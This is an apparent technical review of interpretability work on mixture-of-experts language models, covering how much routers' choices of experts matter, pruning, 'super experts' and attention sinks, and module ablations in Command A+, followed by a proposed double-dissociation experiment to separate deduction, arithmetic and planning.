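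Larger models can do without some of their selected experts too. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the eight selected experts together receive only 18% of the router's probability, according to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). The model did slightly better with six experts per token than with eight, provided that the six kept the weights they would have had among eight. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B can learn to skip half of its experts with further training.

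The experts do matter as a group, however. When *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) set all the experts in a small model to zero, perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5. A single expert can also matter a great deal for certain tokens. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model with a specially designed router had to continue the phrase "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Disabling one expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is among the study's strongest cases, so it doesn't show how much a single expert typically matters.

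### Comparing the router's choice with alternatives

If many experts are interchangeable, the router's exact choice should matter little on most tokens. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve problems from the hardest level of MATH and kept one correct solution per problem. At each token, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores in a layer and drew 32 alternative sets of eight from them. They drew the sets by adding random noise to the scores, so experts the router favoured still appeared more often. Each set requires as much computation as the router's own choice. They ran the rest of the model with each set and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

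They then grouped the tokens by their average probability under the alternatives: above 90% ("confident"), between 50% and 90% ("ambiguous"), and 50% or below ("fragile"). The table gives the results for the last layer.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
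| How often the router's choice was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The choice among these sets made almost no difference on nearly four fifths of the tokens. On fragile tokens, the best set raised the probability by 20 points. The gain was smaller in the first and middle layers, at 11 and 13 points. In the last layers of three other models, it ranged from 12 points in GPT-OSS-20B to 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

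Picking the best of 33 sets after seeing the results makes the router look worse than it is. If all the sets were equally good and differed only by luck, each would come first 3% of the time, and the winner would beat a typical set by a wide margin. On fragile tokens, the router's choice came first less often than that, but it ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% by chance. Its probability was also close to the average of the alternatives. The router's choice is probably middling, with noise making some alternatives score much higher and others much lower. These results suggest that, on difficult tokens, the exact set it selects is about as good as another set drawn from the experts it ranks highly, which is a milder criticism than the 20-point gap implies.

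Training gives the router little opportunity to do better. If $y$ is the layer's output, $z_j$ the score of expert $j$ and $L$ the loss on the next token, the training signal for that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_y L \cdot \big(E_j(h) - y\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran} \\ 0 & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

Training raises the router's score for an expert that ran if more of that expert's output would have lowered the loss. When the router picks eight experts, the ninth-ranked expert gets no such signal, even if it would have predicted the token better than those eight. Load balancing doesn't make this comparison either, because it depends only on how the router distributes tokens.

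Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, to select more often the sets of experts that had done better. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B then solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts at each. Some failures therefore come from the selection of experts and not from a lack of ability in the experts.

The probability of the next token is an imperfect measure of good reasoning. A proof might continue equally well with "So" or "Hence", but a set of experts that favours "Hence" scores badly if the recorded solution has "So". The team also changed one layer at a time and did not label the tokens by kind of reasoning. Still, the results show a weakness in counting how often experts are selected over a whole trace. Most selections happen at tokens where other experts would have done as well, so an expert can look characteristic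 of planning because of selections that had no effect on the plan.

### What selection counts can establish

Counts of how often each expert is chosen are more useful for deciding which experts can be removed without hurting performance on a whole subject, provided the counts come from text on that subject. Liu and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they counted selections on general web text, the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 80.2% to 19.6%, and its score on a set of coding problems fell from 87.1% to zero. When they counted on mathematics instead, the MATH-500 score was 79.4%, and when they counted on code, the coding score was 86.2%. Counts made on mathematics therefore help identify which experts mathematics needs, but they don't show what those experts do, since experts for digits or notation would be just as necessary as experts for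 reasoning.

The most frequently chosen experts may not be the ones that matter most, even when the text used to count selections matches the task. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, prepared a reduced set of experts for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and found that choosing them by selection frequency alone lowered accuracy. With half the experts removed, Liu and colleagues also got better results on both mathematics and code when their scores included the size of an expert's output.

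The clearest cases where selection frequency fails to show an expert's importance involve what Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, call super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts. Disabling them lowered its GSM8K score from 89.6% to 42.4%, while disabling three random experts had no measurable effect. In DeepSeek-R1, disabling ten experts reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.3% to zero, although perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Ali and colleagues found that pruning by frequency would have removed a super expert from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which collapses without it.

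Removing these super experts hurts mathematics most in several of the models, but they are not reasoning specialists. They produce extremely large values on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Attention heads throughout the model direct much of their attention to these tokens, and Su and colleagues found that this pattern breaks down without the super experts. Removing them therefore also harms the processing of tokens on which they never ran. An expert that never appears in routing records of deduction could still be necessary for it, because attention can carry what the expert computed on an earlier token into the deduction.

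## Whether removing experts disables one kind of reasoning and spares the rest

No published study appears to have removed the experts that run during deduction and then checked whether the model could still do arithmetic and make plans. In the nearest test, researchers removed groups of experts associated with broader categories, namely mathematics, code, general questions and three languages. Only removing the Arabic group caused a loss that was clearly confined to its own category. The effect of removing the "super experts" can be mistaken for a selective loss of arithmetic.

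### Six groups of experts in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues studied Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, of which the router selects eight. The team ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much routing weight each expert received. They then formed six groups of 16 experts, each containing the experts whose weight rose most on one kind of text. They fixed the groups and the success criteria before removing any experts, so they could not adjust either to suit the results.

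To remove a group, they barred its experts in the router. They measured the damage mainly by the loss on the correct next token, in nats:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct next token})$$

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 nats if it gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 1.39 nats if it gives it 0.25. If the average loss rises by $\Delta$ nats, the typical probability of the correct token is multiplied by $e^{-\Delta}$. A rise of 0.1 nats cuts that probability by about 10%, and a rise of 1.8 nats divides it by about six.

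A group counted as a module if it met two conditions:

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} > \mu_{\text{random}} + 2\sigma_{\text{random}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{worst other}} \le \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_{\text{target}}$$

The first condition compares how much removing the group harms its own kind of text with the harm from removing each of about ten random groups of 16 experts, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The second requires that the harm to any other kind of text be at most a third of the harm to the group's own kind.

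| Group removed | Rise on its own text | Random threshold | Worst side effect | Limit on side effect | Passes | Passes with uncertainty counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | yes | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | no | no |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | yes | no |
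| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 | no | no |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | 0.03 | no | no |

Removing the Arabic group raised perplexity on Arabic Wikipedia articles from 8.2 to 49, and its worst side effect was well below the limit. The code group failed by 0.009 nats and the Spanish group passed by 0.002. These differences are too small to justify calling one a module and the other not. Salomone and colleagues had run the model in a compressed, 4-bit form. When they repeated the removals at full precision, Spanish narrowly failed and Arabic still passed.

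Mathematics passed by a wider margin, with a side effect of 0.08 against a limit of 0.12. To allow for sampling error, the team also applied a stricter rule, under which the top of the 95% confidence interval for the side effect must be below a third of the bottom of the interval for the target effect. For mathematics, the bottom of the target interval is 0.33, which lowers the limit to 0.11. The group therefore fails if the interval for the side effect extends little more than 0.03 above the estimate. The failure means that the data were too imprecise to confirm selectivity, but it isn't evidence that the mathematics experts also serve other abilities.

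Another weakness of the rule is that it compares only the target effect with random removal, not the side effects. Removing the Spanish group raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, but the threshold for random groups on Arabic is 0.64, so the side effect may be no more than the damage from removing any 16 experts. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Spanish fails because it shares experts with Arabic, although the two groups share only two. The code group's side effect on mathematics is a slightly better candidate for real overlap, because it is 0.17 against a random threshold of 0.15.

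The table also reports side effects only for related categories. It compares languages with other languages, and mathematics with code and general questions, so the result for Arabic doesn't show whether the model could still do mathematics.

### Why mathematics looked separate on one measure and not on another

For mathematics, code and general questions, the table's figures are based on the likelihood the model assigns to a correct solution. The model is given the solution one token at a time and only has to predict the next token. When the model had to answer questions itself, removing the mathematics group lowered its score on MATH-500 by 16 points and its score on MMLU-Pro by 11. The loss on MMLU-Pro is well over a third of the loss on MATH-500, so the group clearly fails by this measure.

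Likelihood can hide damage to reasoning because the model predicts each step from the correct earlier text, even if it would have made a mistake there itself. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right with probability 0.99, it completes the solution correctly 82% of the time. If losing some experts lowers that probability to 0.95, the loss rises by only ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.04 nats per step, but the success rate falls to 36%. The correct answers to the general questions are also very short, so scoring their likelihood requires little reasoning. Salomone and colleagues conclude that mathematics and general reasoning share machinery that can be detected only when the model has to reason.

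A simpler possible explanation is that these experts only do calculations. Removing them would then lower the MMLU-Pro score too, because MMLU-Pro includes questions on mathematics and physics. The samples are also small. The 16-point drop on 25 problems is a difference of four problems, and even if the model lost those four and gained none, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The 11-point drop on MMLU-Pro is about nine of 80 questions. The paper gives random thresholds only for the loss, so it is unclear how much removing 16 random experts would lower accuracy.

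Removing the code group produced the opposite pattern. The score on 60 HumanEval programming problems did not change, but the loss rose by 1.29 nats on the text of coding problems and by 0.62 nats on the text of mathematics problems. These experts help the model predict code as text. Sixty problems are too few to rule out a small drop in programming ability.

Groups of experts, like single ones, can run often and still make little difference. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 727 experts that run almost only on image tokens in Qwen3-VL, a relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B that accepts images. Removing all of them lowered the average score on visual tests by less than one percentage point, no more than removing a random set did. Removing 424 experts that serve both images and text lowered it by 31.5 points. Disabling these 424 experts only on text tokens caused nearly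 all of that drop, while disabling them only on image tokens caused almost none.

### Limits of the Command A+ result

Salomone and colleagues seem to have chosen the experts by number, regardless of layer. They write that the Spanish and Arabic groups share experts 30 and 86 without naming a layer, and they disabled the chosen experts in every layer. Each group would then include 16 experts in each of 32 layers, or 512 different networks, an eighth of the model's 4,096 routed experts. The random thresholds fit this reading, because removing only 16 of those networks would be unlikely to raise the loss on Arabic by half a nat.

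Expert 30 is a different network in each layer, so choosing experts by number would average unrelated ones together. Each group would then miss many relevant experts and include many irrelevant ones, and both errors make a selective effect harder to find. The negative results for mathematics and code may therefore be partly due to how the team formed the groups. The recorded routing weights distinguish layers, so one could form the groups again separately for each layer.

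To check their method, Salomone and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found different experts for languages and for tasks. The Jaccard similarity between the expert sets of two languages was 0.60 on average, compared with 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, the similarity was 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between a language and an ability such as code. The check shows that the method can find separate groups in routing records, but they reported no ablations for Qwen3, so it doesn't show that the removal test would detect a real module. They also had no negative control, a case known to have no modules.

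*Half the Experts, All the Code*, a 2026 study of a model with 256 experts per layer, reports a much sharper separation. The researchers scored the experts on text that was mostly code and removed the lower-scoring half of each layer. Perplexity on code rose only from 5.38 to 5.49, while perplexity on general chat rose from 5.20 to 12.00. In nats, the rises are 0.02 and 0.84, which would easily satisfy the one-third rule with chat as the target. The model also solved as many HumanEval+ problems as before. Removing these experts harmed chat and spared code, which is half of a double dissociation. The other half would require showing that removing a different set of experts harms code and spares chat.

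The results of this study also depend on the measure used. A version with a quarter of its experts left had lower perplexity on code than one with three eighths, but with so few experts left, perplexity no longer predicted whether the model could complete a function correctly.

When Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 widely shared experts, the MMLU-Pro score fell gradually by 11 points, about the same loss as from removing the 16 mathematics experts. If a small common group did most of the reasoning, removing twice as many experts from that group should have caused a larger loss. Grouping experts by number could also have hidden such a group, so this is only moderate evidence against the "standing committee" view.

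### Super experts

Su and colleagues found three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, ten among DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts, and one among the 256 in Mixtral 8x7B. They identified them by the largest value each expert's output reached on ordinary text. To qualify, an expert's value had to be in the top 0.5% of the whole model and exceed a tenth of the highest value, and the expert had to sit in one of the layers where extreme values build up. In Qwen3, the three highest values were 744, 540 and 430. The fourth was 63.5, below the cutoff of 74.4.

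In Qwen3, the extreme values build up over three layers. When the model reads the first token of a text, the router in layer 1 gives expert 68 an exceptionally high score. That expert adds a very large number to the token's vector, and expert 92 in layer 2 and expert 82 in layer 3 make it larger still. The number stays in the vector through nearly all the later layers, where attention heads direct much of their attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when nothing in the earlier text is relevant, the head puts its attention on the sink. Removing the three experts reduced attention to the first token by about 90% in most layers.

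The effect on reasoning is drastic. The table shows accuracy when the models write a reasoning trace before they answer.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before → after removal | DeepSeek-R1, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.0% → 0% | 79.3% → 0% |
| MATH-500 | 88.0% → 1.4% | 97.6% → 4.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.6% → 18.7% | 71.5% → 5.1% |
| Programming | 43.9% → 0% | 63.4% → 0% |

Without the targeted experts, the model repeated itself on nearly every MATH-500 problem until it reached the length limit. Removing random experts from the same layers changed almost nothing.

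With the reasoning trace turned off, the damage to Qwen3 looks more selective. Its score fell by 47 points on GSM8K, but by only three on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, and seven on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Under the Command A+ rule, the limit for losses on the other tests is a third of 47, or about 16 points, so a researcher who used only these three tests would call the three super experts a module for arithmetic. But the model also lost 22 points on MMLU and 20 on HellaSwag, both above the limit, so the verdict depends on which other abilities the researcher tests.

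GSM8K scores probably fall more because the model has to write a chain of correct steps, and any step can go wrong. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to favour the right option, and guessing still gets some answers right. Comparing a long calculation with a multiple-choice logic question would have the same bias.

Two further findings make it unlikely that the super experts specialise in reasoning. Su and colleagues found them in the same positions whether the text was web pages, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code. The positions were also the same in the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. In Qwen3, a search for experts with unusually large outputs would therefore find the same three on deduction problems as on recipes.

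In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found the same three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and showed how they can distort an ablation. The team adapted the model in several ways to label abusive comments, then removed the least-used half of its experts. Two of the adapted versions stopped giving readable answers. When the team kept the super experts and removed the same number of others in their place, both versions worked again, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.77.

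Not every model shows this dependence. The unadapted Qwen3 lost two of its three super experts in the same procedure and still gave readable answers. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that lost one of its two super experts did well on the task. That model has a separate, learned attention sink built into its attention step, which probably makes it less dependent on the extreme values.

Super experts can distort the random baseline as well. A random group that takes 16 of the 128 experts in each layer has a one-in-eight chance of including any particular expert. Among ten such groups, the chance that at least one includes it is

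$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

One such group could greatly raise the random threshold and hide a real effect. Salomone and colleagues do not say whether Command A+ has super experts.

### Arithmetic, planning and deduction

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* is the study that most directly measured how removing experts affects arithmetic. It tested Mixtral 8x7B on adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers, and on non-arithmetic tasks covering five languages and 20 capitals. The researchers scored each expert by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over many combinations of present and absent experts.

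Shapley values help when experts can replace one another. Suppose either of two experts is enough for a task, and the model loses 60 points only if both are missing. Removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The Shapley value gives each expert 30 points, the average of the 60 it contributes when the other is absent and the 0 it contributes when the other is present.

In the first six layers, largely the same experts contributed to all the tasks. From the seventh layer on, the contributions were similar for addition, subtraction and multiplication but differed sharply between arithmetic, languages and capitals. Arithmetic depended most on the middle layers, and capitals on the first and last layers. These results are good evidence that arithmetic and factual recall depend on partly different experts, but they don't compare arithmetic with another kind of reasoning.

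One expert, expert 3 in layer 1, mattered to every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 points from 87.8%, while removing all seven others in its layer did little harm. Su and colleagues later identified expert 3 as Mixtral's only super expert. When the researchers removed the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic, accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 65% to zero. Those 40 presumably included the super expert, and the researchers report no other test of the model with those experts removed, so the drop doesn't show that the model lost only arithmetic.

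An ablation by Zhou and colleagues has a similar limitation. They removed the 10% of expert neurons most important for mathematics from six MoE models, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 1.06% or less. Removing the neurons most important for code lowered scores on two programming tests to 0.40% or less. Removing 10% at random never lowered a score by more than 16 points. But they tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed.

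Their measure of importance also gives higher scores to neurons with large outputs, so it probably ranks the neurons inside super experts highly for every subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the neurons for ordinary chat lowered the HellaSwag score from 77.6% to 34.4% (guessing would give 25%). This model may collapse when it loses any of these sets.

For planning, the nearest evidence is still the steering experiment by Wang, Fayyaz and Peng. When they suppressed 100 execution experts, the model multiplied endlessly, much like the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B without its super experts. The 100 probably included no super experts, which respond most strongly to the first token and so are unlikely to stand out in a ranking by step role. But the resemblance means that endless repetition alone is not evidence of lost arithmetic. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based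 Expert Masking* also maps the experts that run during a reasoning trace, but it does not test whether reasoning needs those experts by removing them.

| Study | What the researchers removed or suppressed | What they tested afterwards | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Fayyaz and Peng | Planning experts, then execution experts | Length and accuracy on competition mathematics | Separate tests of planning, arithmetic and deduction |
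| *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* | Combinations of all 256 experts | Arithmetic, languages, capitals | Deduction and planning |
| Salomone and colleagues | Mathematics, code, general and language experts | Text of each kind, with small tests of accuracy | Divisions within mathematics |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons important to one subject | Tests of the same subject | Other subjects and kinds of reasoning |

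Deduction is the least tested of the three. The mathematics problems in these studies require both deduction and calculation, so a lower score could come from losing either. Han and colleagues used logic tasks that isolate deduction better, but only on dense models.

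## An experiment that could tell reasoning modes apart

When a brain injury takes away one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists must decide whether the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Their main tool is the double dissociation, which requires a second injury with the opposite effect. Researchers could apply it to an MoE model under much better conditions, because they can choose what to damage and repeat the same damage on identical copies. The method can still mislead, so most of the design below consists of controls.

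### Why one lost ability proves little

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts a 1930 observation by the psychologist Karl Lashley. Rats lost the habit of running a complex maze after damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but kept the habit of running a simpler maze even with half the cortex destroyed. This pattern could arise without a separate region for simple mazes, because the complex maze was more demanding. Similarly, Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, point out that many people can walk but not run, although both use the same legs.

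Language models show the same pattern. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), researchers removed groups of components from two models. Nearly every removal cut the score on GSM8K word problems to 0%, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, mostly fell by less than 6%. If almost any removal destroys an ability, losing that ability is poor evidence about what a particular component does.

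The way researchers measure performance can create a dissociation too. Suppose some damage lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1 on every problem. A score of 95% then falls to 87%, while a score of 70% falls to 46%. The second drop is about three times as large, although the damage is identical. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reanalysed nine papers that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of human reasoning, intuitive and reflective. Many of the dissociations disappeared once they stopped assuming that scores change in proportion to the underlying process.

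### Two injuries with opposite effects

Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed the double dissociation in 1955 to rule out explanations based on difficulty. In a well-known example, two patients had opposite memory problems. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Psychologists had believed that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, and Tim Shallice, who later studied KF, at first called the case "theoretically impossible". The case suggested that information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

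Shallice later showed that the definition needs care. The table gives invented scores for a model with one of two groups of experts removed.

| | Deduction | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 80% |
| Group A removed | 78% | 60% |
| Group B removed | 10% | 35% |

Without A, the model scores higher on deduction than on arithmetic, and without B the order reverses, but removing B does more damage to both. A single shared resource could produce these scores if deduction held up under mild damage but failed under severe damage, while arithmetic declined steadily. Shallice's stricter version compares the scores within each column. Removing A must hurt arithmetic more than removing B does, and removing B must hurt deduction more than removing A does.

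No single resource can produce that crossover if having more of the resource never lowers a score. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. If the model is better at deduction without A than without B, removing A must have left more of the resource than removing B did. Being better at arithmetic without B than without A would require the opposite, so a single resource cannot explain both results.

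Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, recommend a test called reversed association, in which the two scores must move together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. An experiment with a crossover usually passes, because both scores are higher in the intact model than in a damaged one, while each damaged model beats the other on one of the two scores. Even then, the result shows only that more than one process is involved. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, constructed a case in which a reversed association appears even though one process completely determines the other.

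*Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists other reasons evidence from patients can mislead, including differences between people before the injury and reorganisation of the brain after it. Neither affects language models in quite the same way, because every copy of a model is identical and the remaining weights do not change when researchers disable a part. Differences in how demanding the tasks are remain a problem.

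### A processor without a Donkey Kong part

Even an exact record of which parts each task needs can suggest the wrong division. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, whose workings engineers understand completely. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

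Some transistors were thus necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, because that game needs an operation that the other two do not. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add binary digits, and are not specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

Chater and Ganis had produced a full double dissociation in an even simpler circuit. It either repeats each incoming letter or holds one letter and ignores the rest. Five kinds of damage abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and 16 abolished both. The circuit uses the same few logic gates for both tasks, even though the obvious conclusion from these results is that each task has its own module.

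The ablations do show that those transistors are necessary for those games. The mistake is to name a part after the task that fails without it. In a language model, experts that handle borrowing in subtraction might be necessary for arithmetic and irrelevant to deduction, yet they would perform only one operation, not a whole kind of reasoning. Jonas and Kording suggest that ablations would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation. A similar test of reasoning would use problems that require as little as possible besides the kind of reasoning being tested, then check the result on new tasks.

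### Backups that hide real causes

Ablation can also miss parts that do matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. If only one rock were removed at a time, the bottle would still break, so neither rock would seem to matter. In other cases, a backup takes over only when the main part fails, and researchers have found attention heads that behave this way.

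When researchers bar an expert in an MoE model, the router picks another in its place. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, found signs that models can reach an answer by another route. After they disabled experts, the models correctly answered 3–4% of the questions they had previously got wrong, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation between runs. If a new route can sometimes correct a wrong answer, it can presumably also preserve a correct one, which would make the disabled experts look unimportant.

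A small effect is therefore hard to interpret. *From Observation to Intervention* removed most of the active experts from OLMoE's middle layers with little harm. Those layers may contribute little to predicting ordinary prose, or later layers may make up for the damage.

Mueller recommends removing parts in combination and activating them where they would normally be inactive. He concedes that nobody had yet found a clear two-rocks case in a large language model. The effects of different parts usually add up, so removing one causes at least a small loss.

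### Three questions about one depot

The experiment begins with short stories that can each end in a question requiring a deduction, a calculation or a plan. Every version of a story contains all the same facts, and only the final question changes. The table shows a simplified example about a delivery depot.

| Kind | Relevant facts | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Vans that carry glass get washed. The washed van leaves last. Van 3 carries glass. | Which van leaves last? | 3 |
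| Arithmetic | Van 1 has 17 boxes and collects 8. Van 2 has 31 and delivers 9. | Which of the two now has more boxes? | 1 |
| Planning | Van 3 blocks van 2, and van 2 blocks van 4. | Which van must move first to free van 4? | 3 |

All the problems share the same topic, most of the same vocabulary and the same form of answer. Real planning problems would need several possible first moves, some leading to dead ends, because a model can solve the simple one above by deduction. Every problem involves more than one kind of reasoning to some degree. To reduce this overlap, the deduction and arithmetic problems could list the order of the steps, and the planning problems could state the result of each move.

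Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) have already separated a task from its wording in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They gave five dense models the same expression, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and asked for either its value or its spelling in words. They also wrote the calculations in both numerals and words. Which connections mattered depended mainly on the task, not on the notation. The study compared arithmetic with language tasks, so it does not show whether arithmetic and deduction use different connections.

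The depot experiment could use both of these controls. Half the stories would write numbers as numerals and half as words, and in an extra task the model would copy out a finished calculation or deduction. If removing the "arithmetic" experts also ruined the copying, those experts probably handle the symbols rather than the arithmetic.

The kinds of problem should also be matched for difficulty, so that the intact model solves about 80% of each, with solutions of similar length. Even with equal scores, one kind may be easier to disrupt than another, so each should include easier and harder problems. If removing a group of experts hurts performance on easy arithmetic more than on hard deduction, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

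### Choosing, removing and restoring the experts

The team would split the stories in half and use the first half to choose the experts. How often an expert is selected is a poor guide to its importance, so they would measure how much each expert's output helps produce the correct answer, using pairs of prompts that differ in one fact and have different answers. They would choose experts separately in each layer and exclude the super experts from every group. A fourth group would contain the experts that contribute most to all three kinds of reasoning, since a search for differences would miss them.

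The second half of the stories is for testing only, because chance alone can produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) damaged a network with a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations at the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose 200 arbitrary groups of experts differ in their effects on deduction and arithmetic by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The most extreme group in each direction will typically show a difference of about 14 points between the two tasks, and a researcher who reports only those two groups will have a double dissociation. Testing on new problems removes the part of this difference that comes from the choice of problems, and damaging random groups of experts shows how large a difference arbitrary damage produces.

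Each random group should therefore have the same number of experts in each layer as the chosen group and run about as often. With 100 such groups, a chosen group that is no different from them has only a one in 101 chance of causing the largest selective loss. Bandarkar and colleagues used a second baseline worth copying, in which they removed experts chosen for a different question. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5% of its correct answers when they removed the experts chosen for each question, an average of 17. It lost 4.4% when they removed random groups of the same size, and 7.4% when they removed groups chosen for a different question. The 7.4% figure suggests that the chosen experts were not just important for answering questions in general. The depot experiment can make the same comparison by using the groups chosen for the other two kinds.

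The team should score every removal on several measures, including final accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the share of valid steps. In Salomone and colleagues' study of Command A+, the conclusion about mathematics depended on which measure they used. The team should also record how severe the damage is overall. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) did this by measuring how far each removal shifted the model's next-token predictions. The paper withdrew one of its measures of selective damage because its value depended on the choice of scale.

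The last step tests whether restoring the experts restores the ability. Switching a group back on in an otherwise intact model proves nothing, because it only recreates the original. The team would instead remove all the chosen groups and many other experts until the model failed at all three kinds, then restore only the deduction group. The share of the lost ability that returns is

$$R = \frac{\text{score after restoring} - \text{score after removal}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after removal}}.$$

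If deduction accuracy fell from 80% to 30% and then rose to 65%, $R$ would be 35/50 = 0.70. This result would be informative if a random group of equal size restored much less, and if the deduction group restored little arithmetic accuracy.

Failure to restore the ability would be less informative, because the experts may need information that other missing experts normally supply. A related test is to raise an expert's weight in an undamaged model. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) proposes this for models that reason poorly about images, on the hypothesis that the router gives the relevant experts too little weight. Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried something similar for factual questions and saw no benefit, although removing the same experts had done considerable harm.

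### What the results could look like

The following accuracy losses, in percentage points, are invented to illustrate what separate reasoning modes would produce in a model that originally solves 80% of each kind of problem.

| Experts removed | Loss on deduction | Loss on arithmetic | Loss on planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 22 | 5 | 6 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| Planning | 6 | 3 | 19 |

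Suppose removing a random group of experts lowers every test score by about 4 points. Removing the deduction group then lowers the deduction score by 18 points more than removing a random group would, and the other two scores by only 1 or 2 points more. Every pair of kinds also shows the crossover within columns. For example, the deduction score falls 22 points without the deduction group and 4 without the arithmetic group, while the arithmetic score falls 5 points without the deduction group and 24 without the arithmetic group. All three groups would meet the one-third selectivity rule that Salomone and colleagues used.

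The next table, also invented, shows three other possibilities. Each cell gives the losses on deduction, arithmetic and planning in that order.

| Experts removed | One shared group | Mixed bundles | Difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 5, 4, 5 | 10, 6, 7 | 5, 9, 17 |
| Arithmetic | 4, 6, 5 | 6, 11, 5 | 8, 14, 25 |
| Planning | 5, 4, 6 | 7, 5, 10 | 3, 6, 12 |
| Important to all three | 38, 41, 40 | 12, 11, 13 | 10, 18, 31 |

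If one shared group does most of the reasoning, removing any of the three specialised groups hurts performance little more than removing random experts, while removing the shared group causes large losses on all tasks. A model could also have both a shared group and separate modes. The first three rows would then resemble those in the previous table, and the last row would still show large losses.

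Mixed bundles produce weak crossovers that are easy to mistake for small modes. This mistake is easier to avoid if scores also fall on tests unrelated to reasoning, for example by 9 points on code and 8 on medical vocabulary.

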